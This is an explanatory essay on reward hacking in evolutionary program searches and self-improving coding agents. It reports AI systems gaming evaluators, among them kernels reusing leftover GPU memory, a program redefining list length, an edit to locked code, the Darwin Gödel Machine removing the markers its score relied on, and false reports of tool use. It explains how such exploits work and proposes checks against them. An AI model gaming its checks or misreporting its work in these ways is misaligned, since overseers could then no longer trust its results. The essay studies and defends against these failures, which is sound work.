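A positive covariance does not show that a candidate has a goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that earned reward for reaching a coin at the right-hand end of each level, and learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. In those levels, running right would have had the same covariance with reward as seeking the coin.

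Many researchers worry about reward-seeking, which means reasoning about how a task is graded and then acting to get a good grade. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the general rule that selection favours a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that causes it to be selected. The essay uses "motivation" only to predict behaviour, without claiming that the network contains a separate part that wants something.

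Reward-seeking meets this condition whenever it improves the score, but so does a good habit learned for one task. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study which of the two comes to dominate. The model sorts attempts at a task by whether they include reward-seeking reasoning. It tracks how often the AI system reasons this way and how skilled it is with and without such reasoning. The basic dynamics resemble the Price equation for a trait that a candidate either has or lacks. Reward-seeking spreads faster when it gets more reward than the alternative and when both are common. In the toy model, each approach also improves with practice.

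With a single task, reward-seeking can win either by earning more reward from the start or by starting level and improving faster. Otherwise the AI system can learn the task directly and never think about reward.

Having several tasks changes the competition because learning on one can carry over to another. A trick for one puzzle may be useless on the next, but working out what the grader rewards could help on both. In the toy model, the rarer the initial tendency toward reward-seeking, the more tasks it needs to take over. The relationship is roughly a straight line on log-log axes, so each tenfold drop in the initial tendency multiplies the number of tasks needed by about the same factor.

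The author then simulated tasks that differed in difficulty and similarity, and the result held as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and carried over between tasks at least as well as the direct skills did. The main uncertainty is whether real training meets these conditions. The toy model also assumes that practice without reward-seeking never improves performance with reward-seeking, which the author admits is probably unrealistic.

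Readers of the essay raised further doubts. One pointed out that arithmetic also carries over between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward, so varied training should favour all general skills, including the ones designers want. Another suggested that motives tied to a particular context might make the best strategies easier to find, which would reverse the predicted advantage. A third wanted the model to account for the effort of developing each skill. If reward-seeking works only once an AI system already has the direct skill, developing both may not be worthwhile.

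Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, develops these ideas into a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers verified it across several models and training methods. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

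Suppose training is fixed at 10,000 attempts. If all of them are on one task, a trick specific to that task gets up to 10,000 chances to improve. If they are split equally across 100 tasks, each such trick gets at most 100 chances, while a strategy that works on every task can still get 10,000.

Observations of large models fit this prediction but don't test it directly. Researchers at OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned increasingly about grading and oversight during some training aimed at capabilities, and they saw the increase in safety tests, capability tests and games. A direct test would need training runs that differed only in how varied their tasks were. *Physics of RL* proposes building small models in which researchers can set the initial tendency toward reward-seeking, then checking whether a weaker tendency is enough when there are more tasks.

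More talk about grading could also be a habit that does not affect what a model does. Højmark and colleagues dealt with this by making the possible goals conflict. They took versions of o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more often with the grader. This is stronger evidence of a change in aims than a rising covariance, because the conflicting goals called for different answers.

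A search that copies whole candidates may favour agents that try to be chosen as parents, which is slightly different from seeking reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make it plausible that an AI system would pursue other things closely tied to its own selection. An agent that understood the selection rule might try to become a parent by scoring well, but it might also interfere with the records from which the search chooses parents.

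A varied task set, such as the one used by AIDE² (a search covered in a later case), therefore cannot by itself rule out reward-seeking. There is still good reason to avoid a narrow set, which would make it easier for candidates to succeed with tricks that work nowhere else. A monitor could log how often candidates reason about their scores, both on tasks that count toward fitness and on tasks that do not. A rise on both would suggest that the habit carries over between tasks, and a test like the one on o3 could then check whether it affects what the candidates do.

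## The AI CUDA Engineer: an evaluator error found by outsiders

The Price equation takes fitness as given, so it cannot show whether an evaluator measures fitness correctly. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a search whose evaluator measured it incorrectly, and readers found the error within days. The system, called the AI CUDA Engineer, evolved kernels, small programs that carry out an operation on a graphics processor. Programmers write them in CUDA, the chip maker NVIDIA's programming platform. Neural networks do most of their computing in kernels, so faster kernels would make AI cheaper to train and run.

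### Four stages and a speed test

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-stage system and applies it to 250 tasks from KernelBench, a benchmark of neural network operations written in the machine learning library PyTorch. In the first stage, a language model rewrites the PyTorch code as a plain function. In the second, it translates that function into a CUDA kernel. It has up to ten attempts and receives a summary of the error after each failure. In the third, several language models propose faster kernels over ten generations, with four kernels in each. Each prompt includes up to five earlier correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and some prompts ask the model to combine kernels that use different strategies. The fourth stage stores successful kernels in an archive and retrieves those from similar tasks as examples for new ones. With these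 examples, the system translated six of 15 operations that it had previously failed to translate.

A kernel counted as correct if its output matched PyTorch's within a small tolerance. Its score was PyTorch's running time divided by the kernel's, so a kernel that ran twice as fast as PyTorch scored 2. According to *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), Sakana averaged its timings over 2,000 runs.

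For 186 of the 250 tasks, the search produced a kernel at least as fast as PyTorch, and the median speed-up on those tasks was 1.52 times. The announcement stressed much larger speed-ups, "as high as 10—100x" (quoted in Clark's newsletter, *Import AI 401*).

### The right answer was already in memory

Graphics memory keeps its old contents until a program writes over them. If an evaluator runs the PyTorch version first and then releases a block of memory that still holds the right answer, the kernel may receive the same block for its own output. If the kernel then does no work, the block still holds the right answer, so the evaluator finds a match and records a very short running time. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes this weakness in kernel evaluators and notes that a kernel can also pass after filling in only part of its output.

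An exploit like this can begin as an ordinary bug, such as a kernel that processes only half of a matrix. This evaluator gave such a kernel a higher score instead of rejecting it, as a sound evaluator would, because kernels that computed less ran faster.

The search could then build on the mistake, because the list of examples given to the language model ended with the fastest kernel as the one to improve on. Reporting only the best kernel for each task also makes a rare error more common in the results. If each kernel had an independent 1% chance of passing falsely, and the search tried 40 per task, about a third of tasks would have at least one false pass (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%). That kernel would probably be reported as the best, because kernels that do the full computation take longer.

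Readers on the social network X became suspicious because the speeds were implausible. One of them measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speed-up, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*. Readers also got different results when they changed the order of the runs, which suggested that something was left over from the PyTorch run. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, noticed a subtle bug in Sakana's code. According to All Global News' *Sakana AI Training Claims Walked Back*, he also pointed out that Sakana had run its benchmark twice and got different timings.

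Sakana apologised and acknowledged in a statement, reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), that a memory exploit had let the system avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases". The company added that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, and said it had made the evaluator more robust and would revise the paper. The chief executive, David Ha, expected the real gains to be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

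In an amended version of the paper, Lange and colleagues credit the X user @main_horse with helping to identify the exploit, which they say affected "a small percentage of cases". The amended version still lists speed-ups of more than 50 times. Lange and colleagues also write that they checked their top kernels on a range of inputs and looked for exploitative code, but these checks were not enough.

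### Tasks with shortcuts

Seven months later, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun et al., 2025) presented a stricter benchmark called robust-kbench. Sakana AI now shows the paper's abstract on the web page where it announced the original system.

A newer version of the search achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks. Removing nearly 90 flawed tasks lowered the average to 1.49. This is within the range Ha had predicted, although it is not a re-measurement of the original kernels.

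Many of the flaws were unrelated to leftover memory. One task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which only rescales each row. A kernel that simply rescaled the rows was correct, but it was 51 times as fast as PyTorch's version because that version needlessly carried out the full multiplication.

In another task, a long calculation ended with a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. The list had only one number, so its share was 1 for any input. One kernel used this constant and ran 124 times as fast as PyTorch. Its code still contained the long calculation but never used the result, so the compiler probably removed it. A reader who skimmed the code might have thought the kernel ran the full calculation.

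The tasks that the later paper flagged had supplied some of the first paper's most impressive results, including all four of the fused operations it highlighted, which combine several steps in one kernel. The later paper's filter removed tasks whose outputs were close to zero or barely changed with the input, and a language model checked for inefficient PyTorch code.

To pass robust-kbench, a kernel must give correct results for different input sizes, random seeds and initial network weights. Lange and colleagues also compared several timing methods and had language models screen kernels before testing. The best kernels for single operations ran up to about 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch in the forward pass, when a network computes its output. Some were still tuned to the input size used in the search and lost much of their speed advantage at other sizes.

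### Checks that could have raised an alarm

A physical limit on speed is one of the simplest checks. A kernel cannot finish before the chip has done the necessary arithmetic and moved the necessary data:

shortest time = max(operations ÷ operations per second, bytes ÷ bytes per second)

With the ordinary method, multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices of 32-bit numbers takes about 137 billion operations. A chip that performs 60 trillion operations per second, which is roughly right for the H100 processors that Sakana used, needs at least about 2.3 milliseconds to do this. If PyTorch takes 2.5 milliseconds, a kernel that uses the same method and precision can be at most about 1.1 times as fast. A measured speed-up of 100 times would almost certainly be an error.

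If one of the matrices is diagonal, the kernel only has to read and write the other one, which takes about 45 microseconds, so it can be about 51 times as fast as a full multiplication. The limit has to be based on the work the task requires, not the work PyTorch does, or it would flag a legitimate kernel. Calculating the limit for 250 tasks takes some effort, but a search could reserve this for kernels with unusually high scores.

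Changing the order of the runs requires less knowledge of the task. If the kernel runs before PyTorch, or if the evaluator first fills the memory with junk, the kernel has no correct answer to reuse. This adds only one run to the 2,000 needed for timing. Fresh inputs alone are not enough, because PyTorch leaves the new correct answer in memory if it runs first. None of these checks would catch the softmax kernel, whose output is correct for every input. Finding that flaw requires testing the task itself, such as by checking whether PyTorch's output changes when the input does.

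A sudden jump in score across many descendants can also be a warning. When the search optimized ResNet-18, an image network, the speed-up rose gradually from 1.04 to 1.44. On the multiplication of lower triangular matrices, which have only zeros above the diagonal, one version of the search reached about 4.4 while two others reached no more than 0.65. Such a difference is worth investigating but does not prove that anything is wrong. About five-sixths of the arithmetic in this task involves zeros, so a correct kernel that skips them could be up to about six times as fast as a full multiplication.

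This alarm also works only if the exploit appears after the search has begun. Two of the largest speed-ups in the first paper, 112 and 59 times, came from the translation stage, before evolution started. The first kernel in the population already had the inflated score, so its descendants would not have shown a jump. A monitor should therefore check the starting candidates as carefully as the later ones.

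### When a faster kernel does not speed up training

An evaluator that works as designed may still measure something narrower than what its designers want. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a workshop study from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, measured how often apparent improvements disappear in more realistic use. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) reprint the study in full in *SpecBench*.

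The agents worked on 43 kernel tasks and could see only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into complete neural networks and measured training speed. They counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel was faster by itself but training was no faster, or if the training test failed. The study also included ten algorithm problems, such as packing and scheduling, from the ALE-Bench benchmark. On these, the agents saw their scores on a few test cases, and the researchers scored the solutions on the full hidden set. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) uses the same design for the kernel tests of AIDE².

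The study used three models from late 2025 and five versions of one agent, with three runs of 100 steps for each combination, for a total of 2,385 runs. Overall, 73.8% of the kernel results and 46.8% of the algorithm results counted as reward hacking. In the basic version of the agent, GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate on kernels (70.5%) but the highest on algorithms (55.7%), while Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest on kernels (84.0%) and the lowest on algorithms (33.3%). Gemini 3 Pro was in between on both.

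These rates probably include many failures that were not exploits. If an operation takes up 1% of training time, a kernel that halves its running time speeds up training by only about 0.5%, which measurement noise could hide. A program that does well on a few scheduling problems and badly on the rest may be overfitted. The study describes some exploits, such as switching off gradient calculations that training needs, but does not report their share of the total.

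The other four versions of the agent sometimes reviewed their own history for signs of reward hacking. Any warning appeared in the agent's later prompts but did not change its score.

| When the agent reviewed its history | Hacking rate, kernels | Hacking rate, algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
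| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Part of the difference on kernels may be chance, since there is no obvious reason why reviews after 15% of steps would help when reviews after 10% or 20% did not. Reviewing each new best score led to the lowest rate on kernels but the highest on algorithms. These results give little reason to rely on an agent's review of its own work while the search still rewards the visible score.

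### More steps and more candidates

On kernels, the share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. The researchers suggest that most of the real gains come in the early steps and that later steps increasingly exploit the visible test.

A simpler explanation may be that the gap grows because more tasks show a visible improvement, while the share of those improvements that fail to carry over stays the same. Suppose that share is always 65%. If the share of tasks with a visible improvement rises from 40% to 90%, the gap rises from 26 to 58.5 percentage points. Measuring the share of visible improvements that fail at each step would show which explanation is right. In either case, a longer search produces more results that look better than they are.

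All five versions of the agent used the same tree search, which kept earlier programs and chose which ones to change further. In that sense they all had a population, so the study cannot show whether having one makes reward hacking more common.

SpecBench provides a partial comparison. Its 30 programming tasks have visible tests that check features one at a time and hidden tests that combine them. Zhao and colleagues compared a tree search with two methods that follow a single chain of changes, one of which also keeps the best program so far. With Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 percentage points under all three methods. OpenAI's Codex did best on the hidden tests with the tree search, but the open-source agent OpenCode had its largest gap with that method. Keeping several candidates therefore did not cause the gap or reliably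 prevent it.

Longer searches did not close the gap either, and in several settings the most severe cases got worse. One agent asked to write a C compiler produced a 2,900-line table that recognized the test programs. But stronger models generally had smaller gaps, even though nearly all models did well on the visible tests, so much of the gap may come from weaker models failing to make their programs work as a whole rather than from deliberate tricks.

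## AlphaEvolve and similar systems: checks before and during the search

Sakana AI fixed its evaluator only after readers found an error in its published results. Designers can also look for evaluator errors before a search starts, or check each candidate during the search. Users of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, have tried both.

### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve follows the usual loop for evolving programs, with a program database, language models that propose edits and an automatic evaluator. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the edits come from two of Google's Gemini models, a fast model that supplies many ideas and a more powerful model that supplies better ideas.

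In mathematics, the candidates are often programs that search for a solution. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. They typically gave each candidate a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best construction it could, and scored the candidate by that construction. One call to a language model can therefore lead to millions of trials that each take little compute. A candidate can also find a flaw in the evaluator by brute force, even if the language model did not write the program to exploit it. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that the choice of evaluator is critical.

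AlphaEvolve has also improved parts of AI systems, including a kernel that Google uses to train Gemini. It found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The cut in training time is the more useful figure, because many kernels that run faster by themselves do not speed up training. The two figures are consistent if the kernel took up about 5% of training time. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google was also regularly using the system to design its AI chips by May 2026.

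Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers in July 2026. As InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) explains, customers run the evaluator on their own machines. They also have to write it, so finding its errors is up to them.

### A critique before the search

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a study of how 11 mathematicians used AlphaEvolve over three months. They were faculty and senior researchers at universities in the United States and Europe, and some rarely wrote code. They created more than 2,300 experiments in combinatorics, geometry and probability, and published several papers on the results.

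For each experiment, a user supplies a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluation function. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function, but reward hacks were still common. One participant reported that a program had defined its own kind of list and changed what "length" meant. Google's experts had earlier seen programs return an unexpected type of data that caused the evaluator to wrongly give a high score.

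A program can do this without touching the evaluator's code. Suppose the evaluator counts spheres by asking Python for the length of the list that a candidate returns. Python gets the length by calling one of the list's own methods, and the candidate can supply a version of that method that returns 1,000 when the list has ten items. Part of the candidate's code then runs inside the evaluation. Saving the candidate's output as plain numbers and scoring it in a separate program would prevent this.

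Before starting a search, users could run their setup in a sandbox and look at the resulting scores and pictures. A language model called the critique agent also checked the setup for patterns that often lead to reward hacks. The AlphaEvolve team had collected these patterns during development and put them in the agent's prompt. A full search can take thousands of language model calls over several days, so finding a flaw before it starts can save a lot of money.

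Bäuerle and colleagues say the critique agent was effective at finding common hacks, but others kept appearing during the search. This is unsurprising, because the agent looked for known patterns in one setup, while the search tried thousands of programs against that setup. Participants also often worked out exactly what they wanted only after seeing some results, so neither they nor the agent could check those requirements beforehand.

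Participants mostly noticed hacks by looking at the score chart and pictures of the constructions, because reading a program of more than 1,000 lines took too long. They often ran a short experiment, watched how the search progressed, and then started a modified version. Unlike repairing the evaluator partway through a run, restarting discards any descendants of the hack.

The study does not show how many hacks the critique agent prevents, because it relies on interviews, messages and usage logs and does not compare searches with and without the agent. Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge that they have limited evidence that their tools are effective.

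### Google's advice to customers

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns customers about three risks. The search may raise one part of a combined score and neglect the rest. It may break a rule if the gain in score exceeds the penalty. It may also exploit flaws in the evaluator, such as rounding errors. The guide recommends adjusting the weights, raising the penalties and validating the top-scoring candidates on held-out data.

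It also recommends several checks on the programs themselves. The evaluator should reject programs that use certain risky Python features, such as those that run new code, and should confirm that code outside the editable part has not changed. It should run the evolved function twice on the same input and check that the outputs match. It should flag any program that finishes in microseconds, because that program has probably hard-coded the answer. Customers should keep the scoring code in a separate file that the language model cannot see.

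The list with a false length would probably pass all of these checks. Defining a new kind of list is not one of the banned features, the locked code stays the same, and both runs give the same output in a normal amount of time. Without reading an evaluator's code, a language model can still guess that the evaluator counts items. Like the critique agent, these checks mostly target known tricks, but they take very little compute and can run on every candidate.

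Two Google Cloud guides seem to conflict on how to score incorrect candidates. *Quantify the optimization target* says that an incorrect candidate should get a failing score however fast it is, and calls this the primary defence against gaming. *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit, because a program that passes four of five tests is closer to correct than one that passes none.

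Partial credit is risky if speed can make up for errors. Suppose the score is a program's speed-up minus w times the share of tests it fails. A correct program that doubles the speed scores 2. A wrong program that is 100 times as fast and fails one test in five scores 100 − 0.2w, which is higher unless w is at least 490. A weight of 10,000, the size of penalty Google suggests, would be enough in this case.

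Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* describes a safer arrangement, in which only programs that pass the correctness tests go on to the speed test. Incorrect programs can still receive credit for the tests they pass, but their speed can't raise their scores.

### A cache policy that deleted nothing

When a language model reads a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word). This cache uses a lot of memory, so an eviction policy deletes the entries that seem least important. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) evolved such policies with OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. Each candidate policy scored every token and returned a list of tokens to keep. Its fitness depended on how well a language model then did on RULER,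 a set of tests that use long prompts.

In two of four related runs, the best policy scored 95.6 while supposedly deleting 88% of the cache. The researchers found this suspiciously close to the 95.7 the model scored with its whole cache, so they checked which tokens the policies kept and found that the policies had deleted none.

The original code moved the k highest-scoring tokens to the end of a list and returned the last k. A language model's edit removed the instruction that cut the list, so the function returned every token. The evaluator measured accuracy but never checked how many tokens remained, so a policy that deleted nothing looked like the best one.

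A score of 95.6 can be legitimate. The researchers' best policy, called FRC, scored exactly 95.6 when it deleted only 25% of the cache. At 88% deletion, it scored 84.6 and the best existing method scored 70.6. An alarm based on the score would therefore have to account for how much of the cache was deleted, whereas counting the remaining tokens works at any setting.

The researchers changed the evaluator to treat the output of any policy that keeps the wrong number of tokens as invalid instead of giving it a low score, so such a policy cannot enter the archive. They then restored the missing instruction in both policies and tested them again. The scores fell to 68.2 and 27.0, so neither policy beat the best existing method.

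The second failure happened in a longer run of 1,500 iterations. The researchers had put the function that selects tokens outside the part of the program that the language model was meant to edit. They marked the boundary with comments, but OpenEvolve did not enforce it, and its standard prompt did not mention it.

At iteration 1,073, the best policy scored 90.7 on the larger of the evaluator's two tests. By iteration 1,264, a new policy had scored 95.6, which again matched the score with a full cache. The researchers inspected the code and found the same instruction missing, this time from the locked function. They discarded this policy and reported the one from iteration 1,073.

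That was a sensible choice, but it means people picked the result after seeing what went wrong later. The other two runs of this experiment stalled, so the researchers call the result only suggestive. The search had already dropped the earlier policy in favour of the hack, which is a good reason to keep a record of every former leader.

Poudel and colleagues propose changing OpenEvolve to reject edits outside the markers, which would take about ten lines of code. They also suggest mentioning the markers in the prompt and having the evaluator check for policies that keep everything. Comparing the locked code, as Google advises, would have caught the second failure but not the first, where the language model changed code it was allowed to edit.

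The same instruction disappeared in three separate runs, so removing a hack once may not be enough. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) found similar repetition in 121 searches, where about 30% of the added lines of code were exact copies of lines deleted earlier.

### Vesper: an agent that inspects each candidate

Counting tokens works because someone has specified how many a policy should keep. Ishibashi and colleagues' system, Vesper, can also look for hacks that no rule covers, because a second agent judges programs and bars suspicious ones from becoming parents.

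The Vesper experiments used a standard problem in which 26 circles must be placed in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. Every search had a limit of 40 million tokens, including those used by the judge, which was always GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. The table gives averages over two runs, except for the best score, which is the higher of the two. In some searches, the agents could look up past attempts.

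| Searching model | Could look up past attempts | Flagged as hacks | Candidates without judge | Candidates with judge | Best score without judge | Best score with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 452 | 338 | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 742 | 568 | 2.63599 | 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0% | 110 | 101 | 2.63586 | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 90 | 87 | 2.63598 | 2.61232 |

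The scores without a judge exclude anything above 3. Before this correction, the stronger model's best scores were above 10 billion, which is impossible because the sum of the radii cannot exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. This limit holds because the 26 circles have a total area of at most 1, and for a given total area the sum is largest when all the radii are equal.

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that the judge helped the stronger model. But after they removed the impossible scores, the judge did not improve the best result in any of the four comparisons. With the stronger model, it also reduced the number of candidates by about a quarter. A simple limit on the score would have caught the most extreme hacks with almost no overhead. The judge could still be useful against subtler hacks, such as a program that scores 2.7 by letting the circles overlap slightly.

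It is somewhat surprising that the searches without a judge did so well, since a hack with an enormous score should dominate the choice of parents. They may have found their best valid solutions before the hacks took over. With only two runs of each kind, the differences could also be partly due to chance.

The stronger model produced more hacks, which Ishibashi and colleagues take as a sign that detection will become more important as models improve. Their evidence comes from two models and one problem, and they do not report how often the judge missed a hack or flagged a legitimate program.

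### How reliable are judges, hidden tests and file checks?

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) measured such errors for coding agents. The researchers gave three agents 154 hard programming problems and let them read and edit the script that ran the tests and all but a hidden set of test cases. The agents worked on each problem separately, so the study does not show what happens when a search repeatedly builds on programs that pass a check.

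GPT-5 was one of the judges. Among 308 submissions from two of the agents, it missed two of the 12 that people had identified as misbehaviour (a miss rate of 16.7%) and wrongly flagged three others (a false alarm rate of 1%). Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test case. The true miss rate could be higher, because people did not review every submission that the automated checks had passed.

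Vesper's judge was a smaller model on a different task, so its error rates may differ. If they were the same, its 26 flags among 338 candidates would suggest about 28 real hacks, of which it missed about five, and it would have wrongly barred about three legitimate programs. Five misses might not matter much in a benchmark, but in a search each missed hack could become a parent, and selection would then favour hacks the judge cannot recognize, as happened with Ofria's filter.

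Hidden tests were less informative. Across the three agents, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were reward hacks, three relied on shortcuts that did not solve the whole problem, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other programs from Claude Code took shortcuts but passed every test because the tests covered too few cases. Gabor and colleagues conclude that hidden tests added little to what the judges found. But hidden tests are cheaper to run and, unlike a judge, are hard to manipulate with text planted in the code.

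The check for changes to the test files mostly gave false alarms. In nearly every case, Google's agent had deleted the test script after solving the problem, probably because it had been trained to clean up. In the one case where it edited the script, its solution was correct anyway. This kind of check would be more useful in a search like the one by Poudel and colleagues, where no candidate had a good reason to change the locked code.

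Nine of the problems had faulty tests, most of which rejected some correct answers. The agents hard-coded answers in 22% to 44% of their attempts at these problems, compared with about 2% or less on the others. A review before a search should therefore also check whether the evaluator rejects good solutions, for instance by running it on a few known to be correct.

### What to check, and when

Testing the winning program can reveal problems that earlier checks missed. Pelleriti and colleagues used private tests to rescore the programs that had set new best scores on ALE-Bench contest problems. Two of the four search systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score improved but its rating on the private tests fell by 1,610 points, while OpenEvolve's rose by 1,606.

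Testing only the winner does not show where in its ancestry the problem began. On these contest problems, the median winner was only four generations from the starting program, so testing its ancestors too would take little work. If the designers then chose the ancestor with the best private score, they would need new tests to measure how good it was.

The table compares checks at each stage. Entries in the past tense describe what researchers did, and the others are predictions.

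| Failure | Review before the search | Check on each candidate | Test of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| List with a false length | Works if the reviewer knows the trick | Converting the answer to plain numbers prevents it | Counting the items reveals it |
| Cache policy that deletes nothing | Could show that the evaluator never checks the output's length | Counting the remaining tokens catches it | Checking the remaining tokens revealed it |
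| Edit to locked code | Could show that nothing enforces the lock | Comparing the locked code catches it | Reading the code revealed it |
| Impossible circle packing | Can establish the highest possible score | Rejecting scores above the limit catches it | The score gave it away |
| Overfitting to visible tests | Could show that there are too few tests | Extra tests help but become part of selection | Private tests revealed it |

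Only checks on each candidate can stop a hack before it has descendants. The checks in the table need little computing, but a judge that reads code needs much more. Designers could apply fixed rules to every candidate and send only those with a new best score to the judge. Hacks with lower scores could still become parents, so it would be worth having the judge read the winner's ancestors as well.

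## The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that removed the evidence its score relied on

*Darwin Gödel Machine*, by researchers at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI, the company behind the AI CUDA Engineer, describes a search whose candidates are coding agents that edit their own harness. A candidate may therefore be able to change code that helps produce its score. The system stores every change that led to each agent, which makes a winner's ancestors easier to check. Its developers used this record to work out how one agent got a perfect score without solving the problem.

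### How the agents rewrite themselves

The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on coding tasks instead.

The search starts with one simple agent, a language model with tools for running commands and for viewing and overwriting files. The model's weights never change. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. A second language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and writes a request for one general improvement. The parent makes this improvement to its own code, which produces a child. The system tests the child on 10 tasks, and on more if it does well. A child joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase, even if it scores worse than its parent.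 In the main experiment, about half of the children met these conditions.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, while one that solves 20% has a weight of 0.047. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05 and the two are almost equally likely to be parents. Agents cannot edit the archive or this rule.

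The researchers ran the system for 80 iterations on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, and on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. They also tested versions with one part removed or changed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Initial agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
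| No archive, so only the latest working agent can be a parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The gains came from ordinary engineering. For example, agents learned to replace a single passage instead of a whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The archive helped because it kept agents that scored worse than their parents, and some of these were ancestors of the best agent.

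Two further tests suggest the improvement was partly specific to the conditions of the search. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which consists mostly of tasks the search had not used, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, so about two-thirds of the gain carried over. The researchers also put other language models into the finished agents. On SWE-bench, the best agent's harness raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%, but on Polyglot, the harness that had greatly improved o3-mini's score raised the scores of two Claude models by less than 1.5 points each.

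The model that requested improvements could see the benchmark's private tests, so it could have leaked answers. The researchers read the logs and edits and found no sign of this.

### False reports of tool use

The agents sometimes claimed to have run tools they had not run. When its input became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model inside the agents, tended to write out a tool call and its result as ordinary text. In one log it reported that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, but it had not run any. Sakana AI's announcement of the system, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, explains that such a log became part of the agent's input, so the agent later treated its code as having passed.

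The researchers ran a separate search to see whether the agents could stop the language model from imitating tool calls. Whenever an agent actually used a tool, its code added special markers to the log. The evaluator looked for these markers in text the language model had written itself, where they meant that it had imitated a call.

Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for not falsely reporting tool use and, if it met that condition, up to one more for using a tool in every call to the language model. Its final score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2. The researchers thought three tasks were enough because an agent that falsely reported tool use on one would probably do so on others. But an agent that did this on a random 10% of tasks would have a 73% chance of completing all three without a false report.

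After 150 iterations, an agent called node 96 had the second-highest score, 1.67. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool use, which made false reports easier to recognize. They then tried several remedies, such as deleting a reported tool call from the text if no tool had run. This removes the markers the evaluator looks for, but also the false report itself, so the agent can no longer mistake it for a real result. The researchers counted node 96 as a partial solution, not a hack.

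Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits in its lineage. In the second edit, the agent replaced the markers with a structured record of each tool's name, input and result, although its instructions said not to change the markers. The language model then had no markers in the log to copy, so the evaluator found no false tool use. The researchers concluded that the agent had not solved the problem. They do not explain how it also earned full marks for using tools in every call.

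### Why hiding the checking functions was not enough

The researchers had kept agents from seeing the functions that checked for false tool use while the agents edited their code. They report that reward hacking was more frequent when agents could see these functions, which is plausible because an agent that can read the check can see exactly what to remove. But they give no figures for either condition, so readers can't tell whether hiding the functions prevented most hacks or only a few.

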